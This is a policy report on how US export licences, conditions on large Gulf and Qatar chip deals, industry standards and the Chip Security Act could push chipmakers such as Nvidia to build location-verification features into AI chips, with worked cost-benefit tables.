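Congress may take some of these decisions away from BIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Under the act, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a chip like the H200 for China or another "country of concern". Congress could then pass a resolution to block the sale, although it would probably need enough votes to override a presidential veto. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell these countries more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell products.

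The bill would also cancel existing licences for these sales and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping America's lead in AI. In July 2026, *Tech* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website, described plans to add a version of the bill to the Senate's NDAA along with the Chip Security Act. That version would ban sales of the most powerful chips for 18 months instead of two years.

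The bill would let a "trusted United States person", such as a large American cloud company, send chips to countries outside the restricted group without some of the usual licences. Khawam explains that the company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips and meet security standards, and Tom's Hardware reports that it would also face audits. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to consider opening the programme to companies from allied countries.

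The bill would probably weaken chipmakers' incentive to build governance features. It would bar licences to sell Blackwell chips to China, however good the chips' features were. Trusted status depends on who owns the chip and how they protect it, so a chipmaker could sell more through American cloud companies without building any features. This approach is reasonable because a chip that Amazon owns and runs in Malaysia is less likely to disappear than one owned by an unknown reseller. But the Commerce Department could make location checks one of its security standards, which would give cloud companies a reason to ask chipmakers for them.

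### Refusing licences or rewarding the feature

BIS could use licences to get a feature built in two basic ways, which would affect a chipmaker quite differently. It could refuse licences for chips without the feature, or it could give chips with the feature quicker or larger approvals.

In the earlier example, a company exports 1 million chips a year and earns $21,000 on each. The feature costs $70 million and drives away 1% of buyers, for a total cost of $280 million. Suppose 400,000 of those exports need a licence and BIS currently approves all of them. The table compares each outcome with the company's profit today.

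| Policy | Company doesn't build | Company builds | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses licences without the feature | −$8.4bn | −$280m | +$8.12bn |
| BIS licenses extra chips with the feature, equal to 5% of exports | $0 | +$770m | +$770m |
| BIS decides three months sooner with the feature | $0 | −$70m | −$70m |

The last row assumes customers will wait for their chips, so the only benefit of speed is getting the $8.4 billion in profit three months earlier. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that is worth $210 million, which doesn't quite cover the cost. Speed would be worth much more if customers bought something else, or if a new generation of chips made the old ones less valuable during the wait.

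Refusing licences gives the company more than ten times as strong a reason to build the feature as offering extra sales. It also works for small companies. An exporter of 20,000 chips would lose $168 million if BIS refused 40% of its sales, but could build the feature for about $55 million, including the cost of lost buyers. Offering the same company extra sales would make building worthwhile only if the increase were very large.

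Refusing licences for chips that lack the feature would leave every chipmaker worse off than it is today, so chipmakers would have good reason to lobby against the policy. They might also look for ways around it. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below an earlier export limit, and it could do something similar if only chips above a certain level needed the feature. Companies may also doubt that BIS would carry out the threat, because refusing licences costs the United States export sales and the administration reversed its own block on the H20 within months.

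A reward benefits a chipmaker that builds the features without penalising one that doesn't. The chipmaker's main worry is that BIS won't grant the licences, because case-by-case review doesn't guarantee approval. In the example, extra licences are worth $1.05 billion, so the chipmaker would want at least a 27% chance of getting them to cover its $280 million cost. For sales to China, it would also have to consider the chance that the Chinese government would block the purchase. A licence exception is a stronger offer than case-by-case review because the exporter can tell in advance from its terms whether it qualifies.

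CSIS favours the reward approach. It proposes voluntary verification, with easier access for companies that take part and penalties for those that persistently break the rules.

The two approaches can also work in sequence. BIS could start by offering an exception for chips with a ping-based location check, then, a year later, refuse licences for chips without one. This would give companies that add the check early an advantage, and a year should be long enough for a firmware update that might take six months. New hardware would need a longer gap. The approach depends on companies believing that BIS will still want the feature when the second stage begins.

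A chip shortage weakens both approaches, because other customers would take the chips that BIS refused to license.

### Rules that change too quickly

Governments like licence conditions because they can change them quickly, but this also makes the conditions unreliable for companies. BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. The H20 went from licence-free to blocked to licensed within the same year, and the H200 moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review a few months later.

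This matters less for cheap software. In the example with 5% more sales, the company would recover its engineering costs in about a month, so even a short-lived reward could be worth pursuing. A change to the silicon takes more than two years and earns the company nothing until the new chips are on sale, and by then a new president could have replaced the policy. Licence conditions are therefore much better suited to attestation and ping-based location checks than to tamper protection or workload verification.

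BIS also doesn't fully control its own rules. BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. A chipmaker that gets an informal promise from BIS officials therefore can't be sure that the rest of the government will honour it.

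Legislation would make the policy more stable. For example, the AI OVERWATCH Act would lock in its definitions of restricted chips for at least 24 months after the administration sends its AI strategy to Congress. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the remote access rule a statutory basis, probably because it wants to know which rules will last. Legal challenges are also possible. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past remote access contestable. A condition requiring a feature in an exported chip seems easier to defend legally, because it concerns the physical export of a product.

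### Too few staff

BIS may not have the staff to run a more demanding system. In April 2026 it gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries more than eight extra months, until the end of the year, to apply for approved status. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS extended the deadline because it needed more time to process applications. The administration has proposed raising BIS's budget by $215 million, and ITI, the trade association that opposes mandatory tracking, supports the increase.

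BIS has since taken on licences for five more countries and for data centres worldwide. By comparison, it expected the H200 policy to add only about 100 applications a year. If the new requirements lead to long delays, a faster route for verified chips will be worth more to chipmakers, but BIS will also find it harder to provide one that needs an official to review each case. An automatic exception would take less staff time, though BIS would still need people to follow up on failed location checks and would have to be willing to withdraw the exception from companies that abused it.

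### Chips and sales outside the licence system

The AI Diffusion Rule would have brought almost every foreign sale into the licence system, but its reach was a large part of why it was unpopular. The system that replaced it does not cover sales within the United States, to most allied countries, or to American companies in the five newly added countries.

A chipmaker could switch on a firmware feature only for customers who need a licence. Fewer buyers would then be put off by tracking, but smugglers could buy through countries where location checks aren't required. BIS could extend the licence requirement to those countries, but only after smugglers had started using them. If the feature were built into the silicon, designing a separate chip for each market would probably be too expensive, so a condition on some sales could get the hardware into chips sold everywhere, even if the chipmaker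 left it switched off where it wasn't required.

Licence conditions are harder to apply to chips already abroad. Under the remote access rule, BIS claims some authority over these chips, since an owner needs a licence to start providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even if that use wasn't part of the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. But BIS can't add a new component to a chip already in a server, and it has little power over an owner who doesn't plan to buy more chips.

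Most large data-centre operators plan to buy more chips, so BIS could reach some of the older ones by making new licences depend on the buyer installing location software on the compatible chips it already owns. Nvidia's location software is an optional update, so this wouldn't require new hardware. The condition wouldn't find chips that had already been smuggled, because their owners wouldn't apply for a licence, but it could make it harder for an approved buyer to quietly sell its old chips when new ones arrive. The chipmaker would bear little extra cost and would have a reason to support the software on older models, since its next sale would depend on it.

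## Attaching conditions to large foreign chip deals

A single routine order is usually too small to change what a chipmaker builds. At the worked example's margin, an order for 500 chips earns $10.5 million, far less than the $50 million needed to engineer the feature, so the company would give up the order if BIS made the feature a condition of that one licence. An order for 100,000 chips earns $2.1 billion, against a total feature cost of $52 million, so the company should build the feature even if doing so raises its chance of getting the licence by only 2.5 percentage points.

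BIS can reach the same scale by putting a condition in every licence, but it then has to write one rule for all kinds of buyers. In a large deal it negotiates with one buyer about a few known buildings, and a buyer that badly wants the chips will also press the chipmaker to meet the condition. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily the region has bet on Nvidia, with a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi and data centres planned in Saudi Arabia.

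The government's bargaining power is limited because it wants these deals too, for the export revenue, investment and diplomatic help. It also loses most of that power once the chips have arrived. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else, although a multiyear deal is still valuable to a company with such large commitments to buy future supply.

### The deals so far

In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft said a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, backed the investment.

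The US government signed AI partnership agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025, but companies there still needed permission to buy US AI chips. The first large approvals came that November, when the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain were each allowed to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*, so its approval covered about 6% of that number.

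That left the government with plenty to offer in return for good behaviour, but it gave up most of this leverage over the UAE eight months later. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the UAE government and a list of approved companies, including G42, buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The reasons Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military* include the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. None of them concerns how well G42 had looked after its chips. BIS has kept one threat, warning in its November 2026 remote access rule that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

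In the largest deal, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). This was a company announcement with no government conditions attached. But Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds the same day, so some of the chips in Israel will presumably have to run its monitoring software.

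| Deal | Chips | Status in December 2026 | Security conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents each | Approved; G42 no longer needs a licence | Unspecified security and reporting requirements |
| UAE easing, July 2026 | No limit reported | In force | Buyers must be on the approved list |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Agreed | Physical access, remote access, customer checks |
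| Nvidia's partners in Israel, November 2026 | More than 200,000 by 2030 | Announced by Nvidia | None reported |

### Conditions on the buyer, not the chip

None of the public conditions requires anything of the chip itself. The Qatar terms, which are the most specific, cover the security of buildings and staff, who can log in remotely, and who rents the computing power. The Commerce Department described these terms as like those in its earlier deals in the region, so the unpublished Emirati and Saudi terms are probably similar.

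Little is public about enforcement. In both the 2025 and the 2026 announcements, the department said BIS would do ongoing compliance monitoring, but it didn't explain how. BIS is already short of staff, so regular visits to data centres holding 300,000 chips look unlikely. Ping-based location checks could do some of the monitoring, but they can't detect remote access, which may be the larger risk in the Gulf. A state-backed company has little reason to sell its chips to smugglers, but it could rent them to a Chinese company without moving them.

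### A withdrawn rule that tied monitoring to size

In early March 2026, news organisations reported on a draft BIS rule that would have imposed stricter conditions on larger purchases. According to Fudan University's analysis of the leaked details, the lowest tier covered purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, which would have received a limited exemption. Medium-sized installations would have needed Commerce Department approval before a licence application, according to 3DTested. Operators would also have had to disclose how they used their infrastructure and allow American officials to inspect it.

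Under the draft, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their own government to give assurances to the US government, according to Republic World (2026). For 200,000 or more, the requirements under consideration were security guarantees or investment in American data centres. The investment option could undermine the security terms in favour of a government's other goals, because a country that could qualify by investing would have less reason to accept verification.

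The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, before it took effect, and an official told reporters that all discussions of it had been preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Its size thresholds would still be useful to a policy designer because they put the heaviest monitoring on the few buyers who could most easily pay for it.

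### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which is in force, promotes complete packages of American AI technology abroad, from chips to applications. The government now calls it the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Consortia of companies apply to join, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

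American officials will offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, lists the other benefits as priority help in dealing with foreign governments, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second route, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for a single deal without offering a complete package.

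Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), applicants must describe their privacy and security measures, and officials consider export-control risks and whether the package follows American cybersecurity standards. The selection criteria don't mention location verification, attestation or any other governance feature.

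A location-check condition would be fairly easy to add. The programme already presumes that a package meets its American-content test if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, is American. The Commerce Department could similarly presume that a package meets the programme's security criteria if the chips can answer a signed location check. The company that supplies the most hardware by value must also belong to the consortium. That will often be a chipmaker, although it could be a server builder or a cloud company.

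However, the reward may be too small. Selection doesn't guarantee a licence, and in the earlier example, getting a decision three months sooner was worth less than the cost of the feature. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A chipmaker has no reason to build a feature in return for help with a sale it already expects to make. The single-deal route seems more promising, because officials could offer support for a sale that is in doubt.

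### A model clause for 100,000 chips

The government can keep its bargaining power for longer by releasing the chips in tranches (instalments), each one only after BIS has verified the last. A clause for a 100,000-chip deal might work like this:

1. The chipmaker gives BIS the public key of every chip and adds a location check to its firmware.
2. BIS puts landmark servers near the data centre, perhaps in the US embassy. A chip passes if its signed reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, which places it within 200 km.
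3. The exporter ships 20,000 chips, and the buyer installs them.
4. BIS releases the next 20,000 once 98% of all the chips delivered so far have passed at least once a week for a month, and inspectors have seen the rest in person.
5. The checks continue on every chip until the buyer retires it.
6. The buyer pays a deposit and gets it back three years after the last delivery, if it can account for all the chips.

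Each chip has its own key, so the buyer can't pass by showing BIS the same 20,000 chips twice. The weekly window allows for chips that are switched off for a while. Inspectors would have to find at most 400 chips after the first delivery and 1,600 after the fourth, which is much easier than counting 80,000.

The deal includes a deposit because the threat to withhold chips gets weaker with each delivery. Suppose the buyer could earn $15,000 more by selling a chip to a smuggler than by using it, and that each undelivered chip is worth $10,000 to the buyer above its price. Selling a whole tranche to smugglers would then gain the buyer $300 million.

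| Tranche the buyer sells | Gain from selling it | Value of the chips it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| First | $300m | $800m |
| Second | $300m | $600m |
| Third | $300m | $400m |
| Fourth | $300m | $200m |
| Fifth | $300m | $0 |

Without a deposit, the buyer would profit from reselling the chips from the fourth tranche onwards. A deposit of slightly more than $300 million, about 10% of the $3 billion price, would remove that incentive if BIS caught every sale. If BIS caught only half, the deposit would have to be twice as large. Making the later tranches smaller would also help, but would put more chips at risk early on, when BIS knows the buyer least.

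For the chipmaker, each tranche is worth $420 million in profit. If the checks delayed each delivery after the first by another month, so that the fifth came four months late, the lost interest at 10% a year would be about $35 million. Adding the $52 million cost of the feature brings the total to about 4% of the profit on the deal. The chipmaker would also have a reason to keep the check working, because a firmware bug could delay its next $420 million. But it would have an equally strong reason to make the check too easy to pass, so BIS or an independent contractor should run the servers.

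New hardware would come too late for the first chips in a deal like Qatar's, but later batches could include it. A deal that runs until 2030 could require tamper protection from 2029, and the chipmaker would know in advance how many sales depended on it.

### Secret terms

Outsiders can't judge a deal's conditions without reading them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called on the Commerce Department to publish its requirements for G42 and Humain. Secrecy is also a problem for chipmakers, because they can't design products for future deals if they don't know what got earlier ones approved.

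BIS could publish the location check, the pass mark and the share of chips that passed. Some terms are reasonable to keep secret, such as a building's layout or its guards' schedule, and governments may offer more in private, but these reasons don't apply to the technical part of the clause. By publishing that part, the government would lose some flexibility, since every later buyer would ask for terms at least as good.

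### Buyers who go elsewhere

A buyer might choose Chinese chips to avoid American checks. CSIS compares this risk to the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worried about American control through its software. The comparison is useful because fighter jets are also large, negotiated purchases. But these countries could buy other jets, whereas Huawei has few AI chips to spare for now. Supplying Qatar's 300,000 chips by the end of 2028 would take about 70% of Huawei's estimated output over that period.

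Qatar has also accepted terms that seem more intrusive than a location check. If a company must already follow American rules on who its customers are, confirming which city its chips are in is a small further concession.

Wealthy buyers may be more likely to negotiate exemptions from the conditions than to buy Chinese chips. The UAE got its exemption without any public sign that verification played a part, and G42 now plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026). If other Gulf states expect the same treatment, they have less reason to accept conditions now. An exemption that required the location check to stay on would partly solve this.

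### Features for one customer

A chipmaker could write special firmware for one buyer and never use it again. In the example, $52 million is small enough next to $2.1 billion for the company to do this. The clause could prevent it by requiring the chipmaker to put the check in its standard firmware for that model, switched off for customers who don't need it, and to publish how it works. A second deal for 100,000 of the same chips would then cost the company about $2 million, plus any profit lost on buyers who object.

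Conditions on these deals wouldn't do much to get chipmakers other than Nvidia to build governance features. The Gulf approvals of 2025 and the Israeli plan were both for Nvidia chips, and AMD has no reason to copy a feature for deals it doesn't expect to win. If the feature puts off some buyers elsewhere, AMD might even gain by leaving it out.

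## Getting rival chipmakers to adopt together

If Nvidia adds a governance feature and AMD does not, Nvidia could lose buyers to AMD, and vice versa. Each company would therefore rather let the other go first, even if both would gain by adding the feature together. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

### A two-company example

Suppose two chipmakers, A and B, are each the size of the exporter in the earlier example. The feature costs each of them $70 million, and a company that adopts it alone also loses $210 million of profit to its rival. If BIS makes licensing easier once both companies have the feature, the easier licensing might be worth $100 million to each. Buyers who object to tracking would have no untracked chip to switch to, so neither company would lose sales, and each would gain $100 million − $70 million = $30 million.

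The table shows A's result first and B's second, in millions of dollars.

| | B adopts | B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | +30, +30 | −280, +210 |
| **A doesn't adopt** | +210, −280 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 210 by holding out and 30 by adopting too. If B doesn't, A gets nothing by holding out and loses 280 by adopting alone. A does better by holding out in either case, and B faces the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hold out and get nothing, though they could have had 30 each by adopting together.

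A rule that binds both companies leaves two possible results, 0 each or 30 each, so in this model the companies should welcome it. But the rule has to be expensive to break. If the government fines any company without the feature, the fine must exceed $180 million to make A adopt when it expects B to adopt, and $280 million when it expects B to refuse. With a fine between those figures, each company will adopt only if it expects the other to.

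An informal bargain might work without a rule. At 10% interest, $30 million a year is worth about $330 million today, more than the $210 million A could make by breaking the bargain for a year. But if the buyers A won stayed for five years, breaking it would be worth nearly $900 million. Private agreements between competitors about what to sell can also expose them to antitrust action.

The dilemma exists only because the reward is small. If BIS rewarded any company that adopted the features with the 5% extra sales from the earlier example, worth $1.05 billion, each company would adopt without waiting for the other.

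### Nvidia's position

The real market is very lopsided. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* cites an estimate from IDC, a market research firm, that Nvidia has about 81% of the market for data-centre AI chips in 2026. Other estimates range from roughly 70% to 86%, depending on whether they measure revenue or units and which chips they include. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that forecasters expect custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves, to account for 27.8% of AI server shipments this year. Nvidia therefore can't account for much more than 72% of shipments, and the 81% estimate is presumably higher because its chips are more expensive.

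A company this large may not worry much about American rivals, because they can't supply many of the buyers it might lose. In the example, if BIS gave Nvidia the $100 million for adopting alone, Nvidia would gain more than it lost as long as fewer than one in seven objecting buyers found another supplier.

Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds fits this account, since Nvidia acted before any law bound its competitors. But the commitment is still vague. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. The requirement also applies to smaller customers with little bargaining power, and not to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle, which together owned 71% of the world's AI computing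 power at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

A common rule is riskier for smaller chipmakers. Suppose a rival exports 100,000 chips a year, a tenth as many as Nvidia in the example, and gets a tenth of the licensing benefit. It still pays the full $50 million for engineering plus $20 a chip, so it loses $42 million even if everyone adopts. That may help explain why the industry's public position is more negative than Nvidia's private one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff told Representative Bill Foster they could do it.

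### Suppliers outside the rule

The most obvious gap in a US rule is that it wouldn't bind Chinese chipmakers. When both companies in the example adopt, each gains only $30 million, which is the profit on about 1,400 chips. Huawei can't replace American suppliers in the Gulf, but it could wipe out the gain for both companies by selling their customers fewer than 3,000 chips, less than 2% of its estimated yearly output. If the full 1% of buyers left for Huawei, the two companies would lose $180 million each, and a binding rule would leave them worse off than no rule. To cover that risk, easier licensing would have to be worth more than $280 million to each company, or about 1.3% extra sales.

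Huawei doesn't seem to be selling many AI chips abroad so far. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it lacks evidence of significant sales elsewhere. But Jason Oxman, the president of ITI, told a House subcommittee that Huawei is trying to export AI chips to the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

Custom chips are harder to classify. Epoch AI estimates that Google had more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly from its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google has mainly used TPUs in its own data centres, so it wouldn't lose chip sales by adding a location check. But if the rule left out TPUs, a customer who objects to tracked Nvidia chips could rent TPUs instead.

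Whether a rule covers TPUs depends on how it defines a covered chip. The 2025 Senate version of the Chip Security Act, as CSIS describes it, would use the export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, so a powerful enough TPU would be covered once it left the country, even if Google still owned it. A licence condition might not cover the same TPU, because BIS exempts many data centres with American owners. This gap will matter more once Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, starts selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports forecasts that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026, against 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market. It also reports that Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the business of helping companies design custom chips, so a regulator could reach most of that market by working with two firms.

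### What standards already cover

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different companies do the same job in a compatible way. Several organisations have already standardised parts of attestation.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Its FIPS 140-3 standard sets four levels of protection for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, and level 3 generally adds circuits that erase the keys if someone opens the casing. In a location experiment that NIST published in 2015, an administrator recorded a server's location in its security hardware, and cloud software kept certain work off servers in the wrong place. This wouldn't stop a smuggler, because a server moved to Shenzhen would still report the location the administrator had entered.

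AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. It wrote the specification for the security chip in most business PCs, and the Defense Department requires that chip in the computers it buys. The group also wrote DICE, a method for deriving a device's identity key from a built-in secret and a digest of the first firmware it runs. If someone alters that firmware, the key changes and the verifier can detect it. SPDM, a protocol from another industry body, DMTF, specifies the messages components use to request each other's identity and firmware measurements.

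The Open Compute Project, which Facebook started so that companies could share data-centre designs, is closest to the AI chip business. When Arm announced its seat on the project's board, it named AMD, Nvidia, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft as fellow members. AMD planned to support the project's attestation specification in its MI400 accelerator, according to *AMD's Mark Papermaster* in Converge Digest.

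AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also developed Caliptra, an open-source "root of trust". It is a small block inside a larger chip that holds the chip's identity and provides a trusted starting point for checking its firmware. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* says designers can put it into CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says the project publishes the specification, circuit design and firmware for any company to use. These pieces already work together across suppliers. Axiado, a security-chip company, has shown its own chip using SPDM to query an AMD-based server, with Caliptra handling identity.

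### What a location check still needs

The main thing these specifications leave out is timing. Ordinary attestation is hardly affected by whether a chip replies in 5 milliseconds or 500, but in a ping-based location check, every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to its calculated maximum distance from the landmark. One solution is for the chip to commit to a secret number in advance, use it to answer the landmark's challenge immediately, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, so that the signing time doesn't count towards the distance. A standard would have to specify such a procedure in detail for different companies' chips to work with the same landmarks.

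A standard would also have to settle how strongly chips must protect their keys, which Tee and Happel regard as the weak point of ping-based checks. It could name a FIPS 140-3 level. The remaining choices are how close the landmarks must be, what signal speed to assume, how often chips must answer, and who runs the landmark servers.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers used for ping-based checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that any method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. By the CSET team's assessment, only physical inspections and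 ping-based checks meet all four tests. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

### What companies and regulators gain from a standard

A common design lets chipmakers share engineering costs. The table compares a company that exports a million chips with one that exports 100,000, again assuming that every chipmaker adopts and no buyers leave.

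| | Large exporter | Small exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own engineering | +$30m | −$42m |
| Companies share one $50m bill in proportion to exports | +$34.5m | +$3.5m |

The small exporter now gains from a rule it would otherwise have opposed. Chipmakers would save less by sharing ping-based checks, because the firmware is cheap, though they could also share one network of landmarks. Sharing would help most with tamper protection, where the engineering is the hard part.

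A shared standard also helps buyers compare products. A cloud company can name the standard in its purchase contract instead of studying Nvidia's and AMD's separate systems. In 2022 SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the processors, networking chips and storage controllers that suppliers sold them for their data centres. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* has since found that cloud companies are increasingly using it. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so two or three of them could probably make a location standard normal too. But cloud companies wanted Caliptra for their own security, and they have much less reason to want a location check.

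Open designs may also reduce the distrust that loses chipmakers sales. A Gulf ministry could have its own engineers read the firmware, confirm that it only answers location requests, and use attestation to check that its chips are running that version. In DQIndia, ITI's Mike Flynn predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and these checks would be a good answer to that advertising.

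With a standard, BIS could write an export rule that requires a location check meeting a named specification, instead of putting pages of technical detail in the rule. The laboratories that already test H200s could test for it. Federal law encourages agencies to use voluntary industry standards where practical. But a regulation normally has to cite a particular edition, so BIS would need to amend its rule when the standard changed.

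CSET suggests that BIS first let companies choose their own method, then, after a testing period, either mandate the best one or keep the flexible approach. Every company could pick the cheapest method during the first stage, so the four tests should apply from the start.

### How standards go wrong

Committees can be slow. NIST started work on FIPS 140-3 in 2005 and approved it in 2019, while AI chipmakers release a new generation every year or two. BIS could set a deadline by announcing that its own specification will apply if the industry hasn't agreed on one within, say, 18 months. That would give companies that might otherwise stall a reason to take part.

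Companies that write a standard can weaken it. CHIPS Alliance says that Caliptra's technical committee consists of its four founders and decides major issues by a three-quarters vote. If each founder has one vote, any two can block a proposal, so AMD and Nvidia could together vote down a location check. They could also accept a weak one. For example, if a chip had to reply to a landmark in Singapore within 40 milliseconds, it could be up to 4,000 km away, and Shenzhen is only about 2,600 km from Singapore. Any committee that sets such limits should therefore include BIS, NIST and engineers who don't work for a chipmaker.

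A company can also comply on paper without making diversion much harder. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" audits as a security mechanism without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give operators time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A chip might also support a location check that its owner never switches on, or contain a certified key store that a badly designed firmware update bypasses. BIS could guard against this by publishing the share of deployed chips that respond correctly to checks, and by paying outside testers to try to make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

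### Getting allied governments to adopt the same requirement

Allied governments could extend a requirement to chips that US law doesn't reach. Taiwan would matter most because TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS, and makes the custom chips of all five of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware. If Taiwan required a location check in every powerful AI accelerator that TSMC exports, the rule would cover start-ups anywhere that use TSMC. It wouldn't cover chips made in China for Huawei, and front companies might still lie about what a chip is for.

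The AI Diffusion Rule offered foreign governments a reward for aligning their policies with American ones. According to the January 2025 summary that The FPS Review reproduced, countries outside the closest group of allies could buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs. They could double that limit by signing an agreement to align their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The offer ended with the rule, but BIS had already used a similar approach in September 2024, when it created a licence exception for certain quantum and chipmaking technologies, open to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. It could create a similar exception for AI chips, allowing licence-free trade in verified chips between countries that require verification.

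Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that useful tracking needs more international cooperation than exists. That is a strong objection to tracing every resale, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that some governments may not help with a registry that includes re-exports. Ping-based checks need less cooperation, since a host government would mainly have to allow a few landmark servers and let inspectors visit sites that fail the checks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will get around any single point of control, so a shared location standard would still need customer checks and inspections.

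Governments face the same dilemma as chipmakers. If Malaysia required location checks and Thailand didn't, some data-centre investment might move to Thailand. BIS's November 2026 rule reduced this risk by adding both countries to the licence requirement on the same day, and BIS could introduce a location check the same way. Host governments might accept the check more easily if they ran their own landmarks and told BIS only which chips had failed it. BIS would then need a few landmarks of its own nearby, in case a host government hid a failure.

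## Writing a legal requirement for all exported chips: the Chip Security Act

A uniform mandate is a legal requirement that binds every chipmaker selling a given class of chip. It makes chipmakers less afraid of losing customers to rivals, because the rivals have to add the same governance features. A statute is also harder to withdraw than a BIS rule. The Chip Security Act is the closest US attempt at such a mandate. Members of Congress have rewritten it several times since May 2025, and the later versions could let a chipmaker comply without changing the chip.

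### The path to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The House text, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, is almost identical to Cotton's but gives the Secretary of Defense no role. Huizenga also drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to add the bill to the previous year's NDAA, but it didn't become law.

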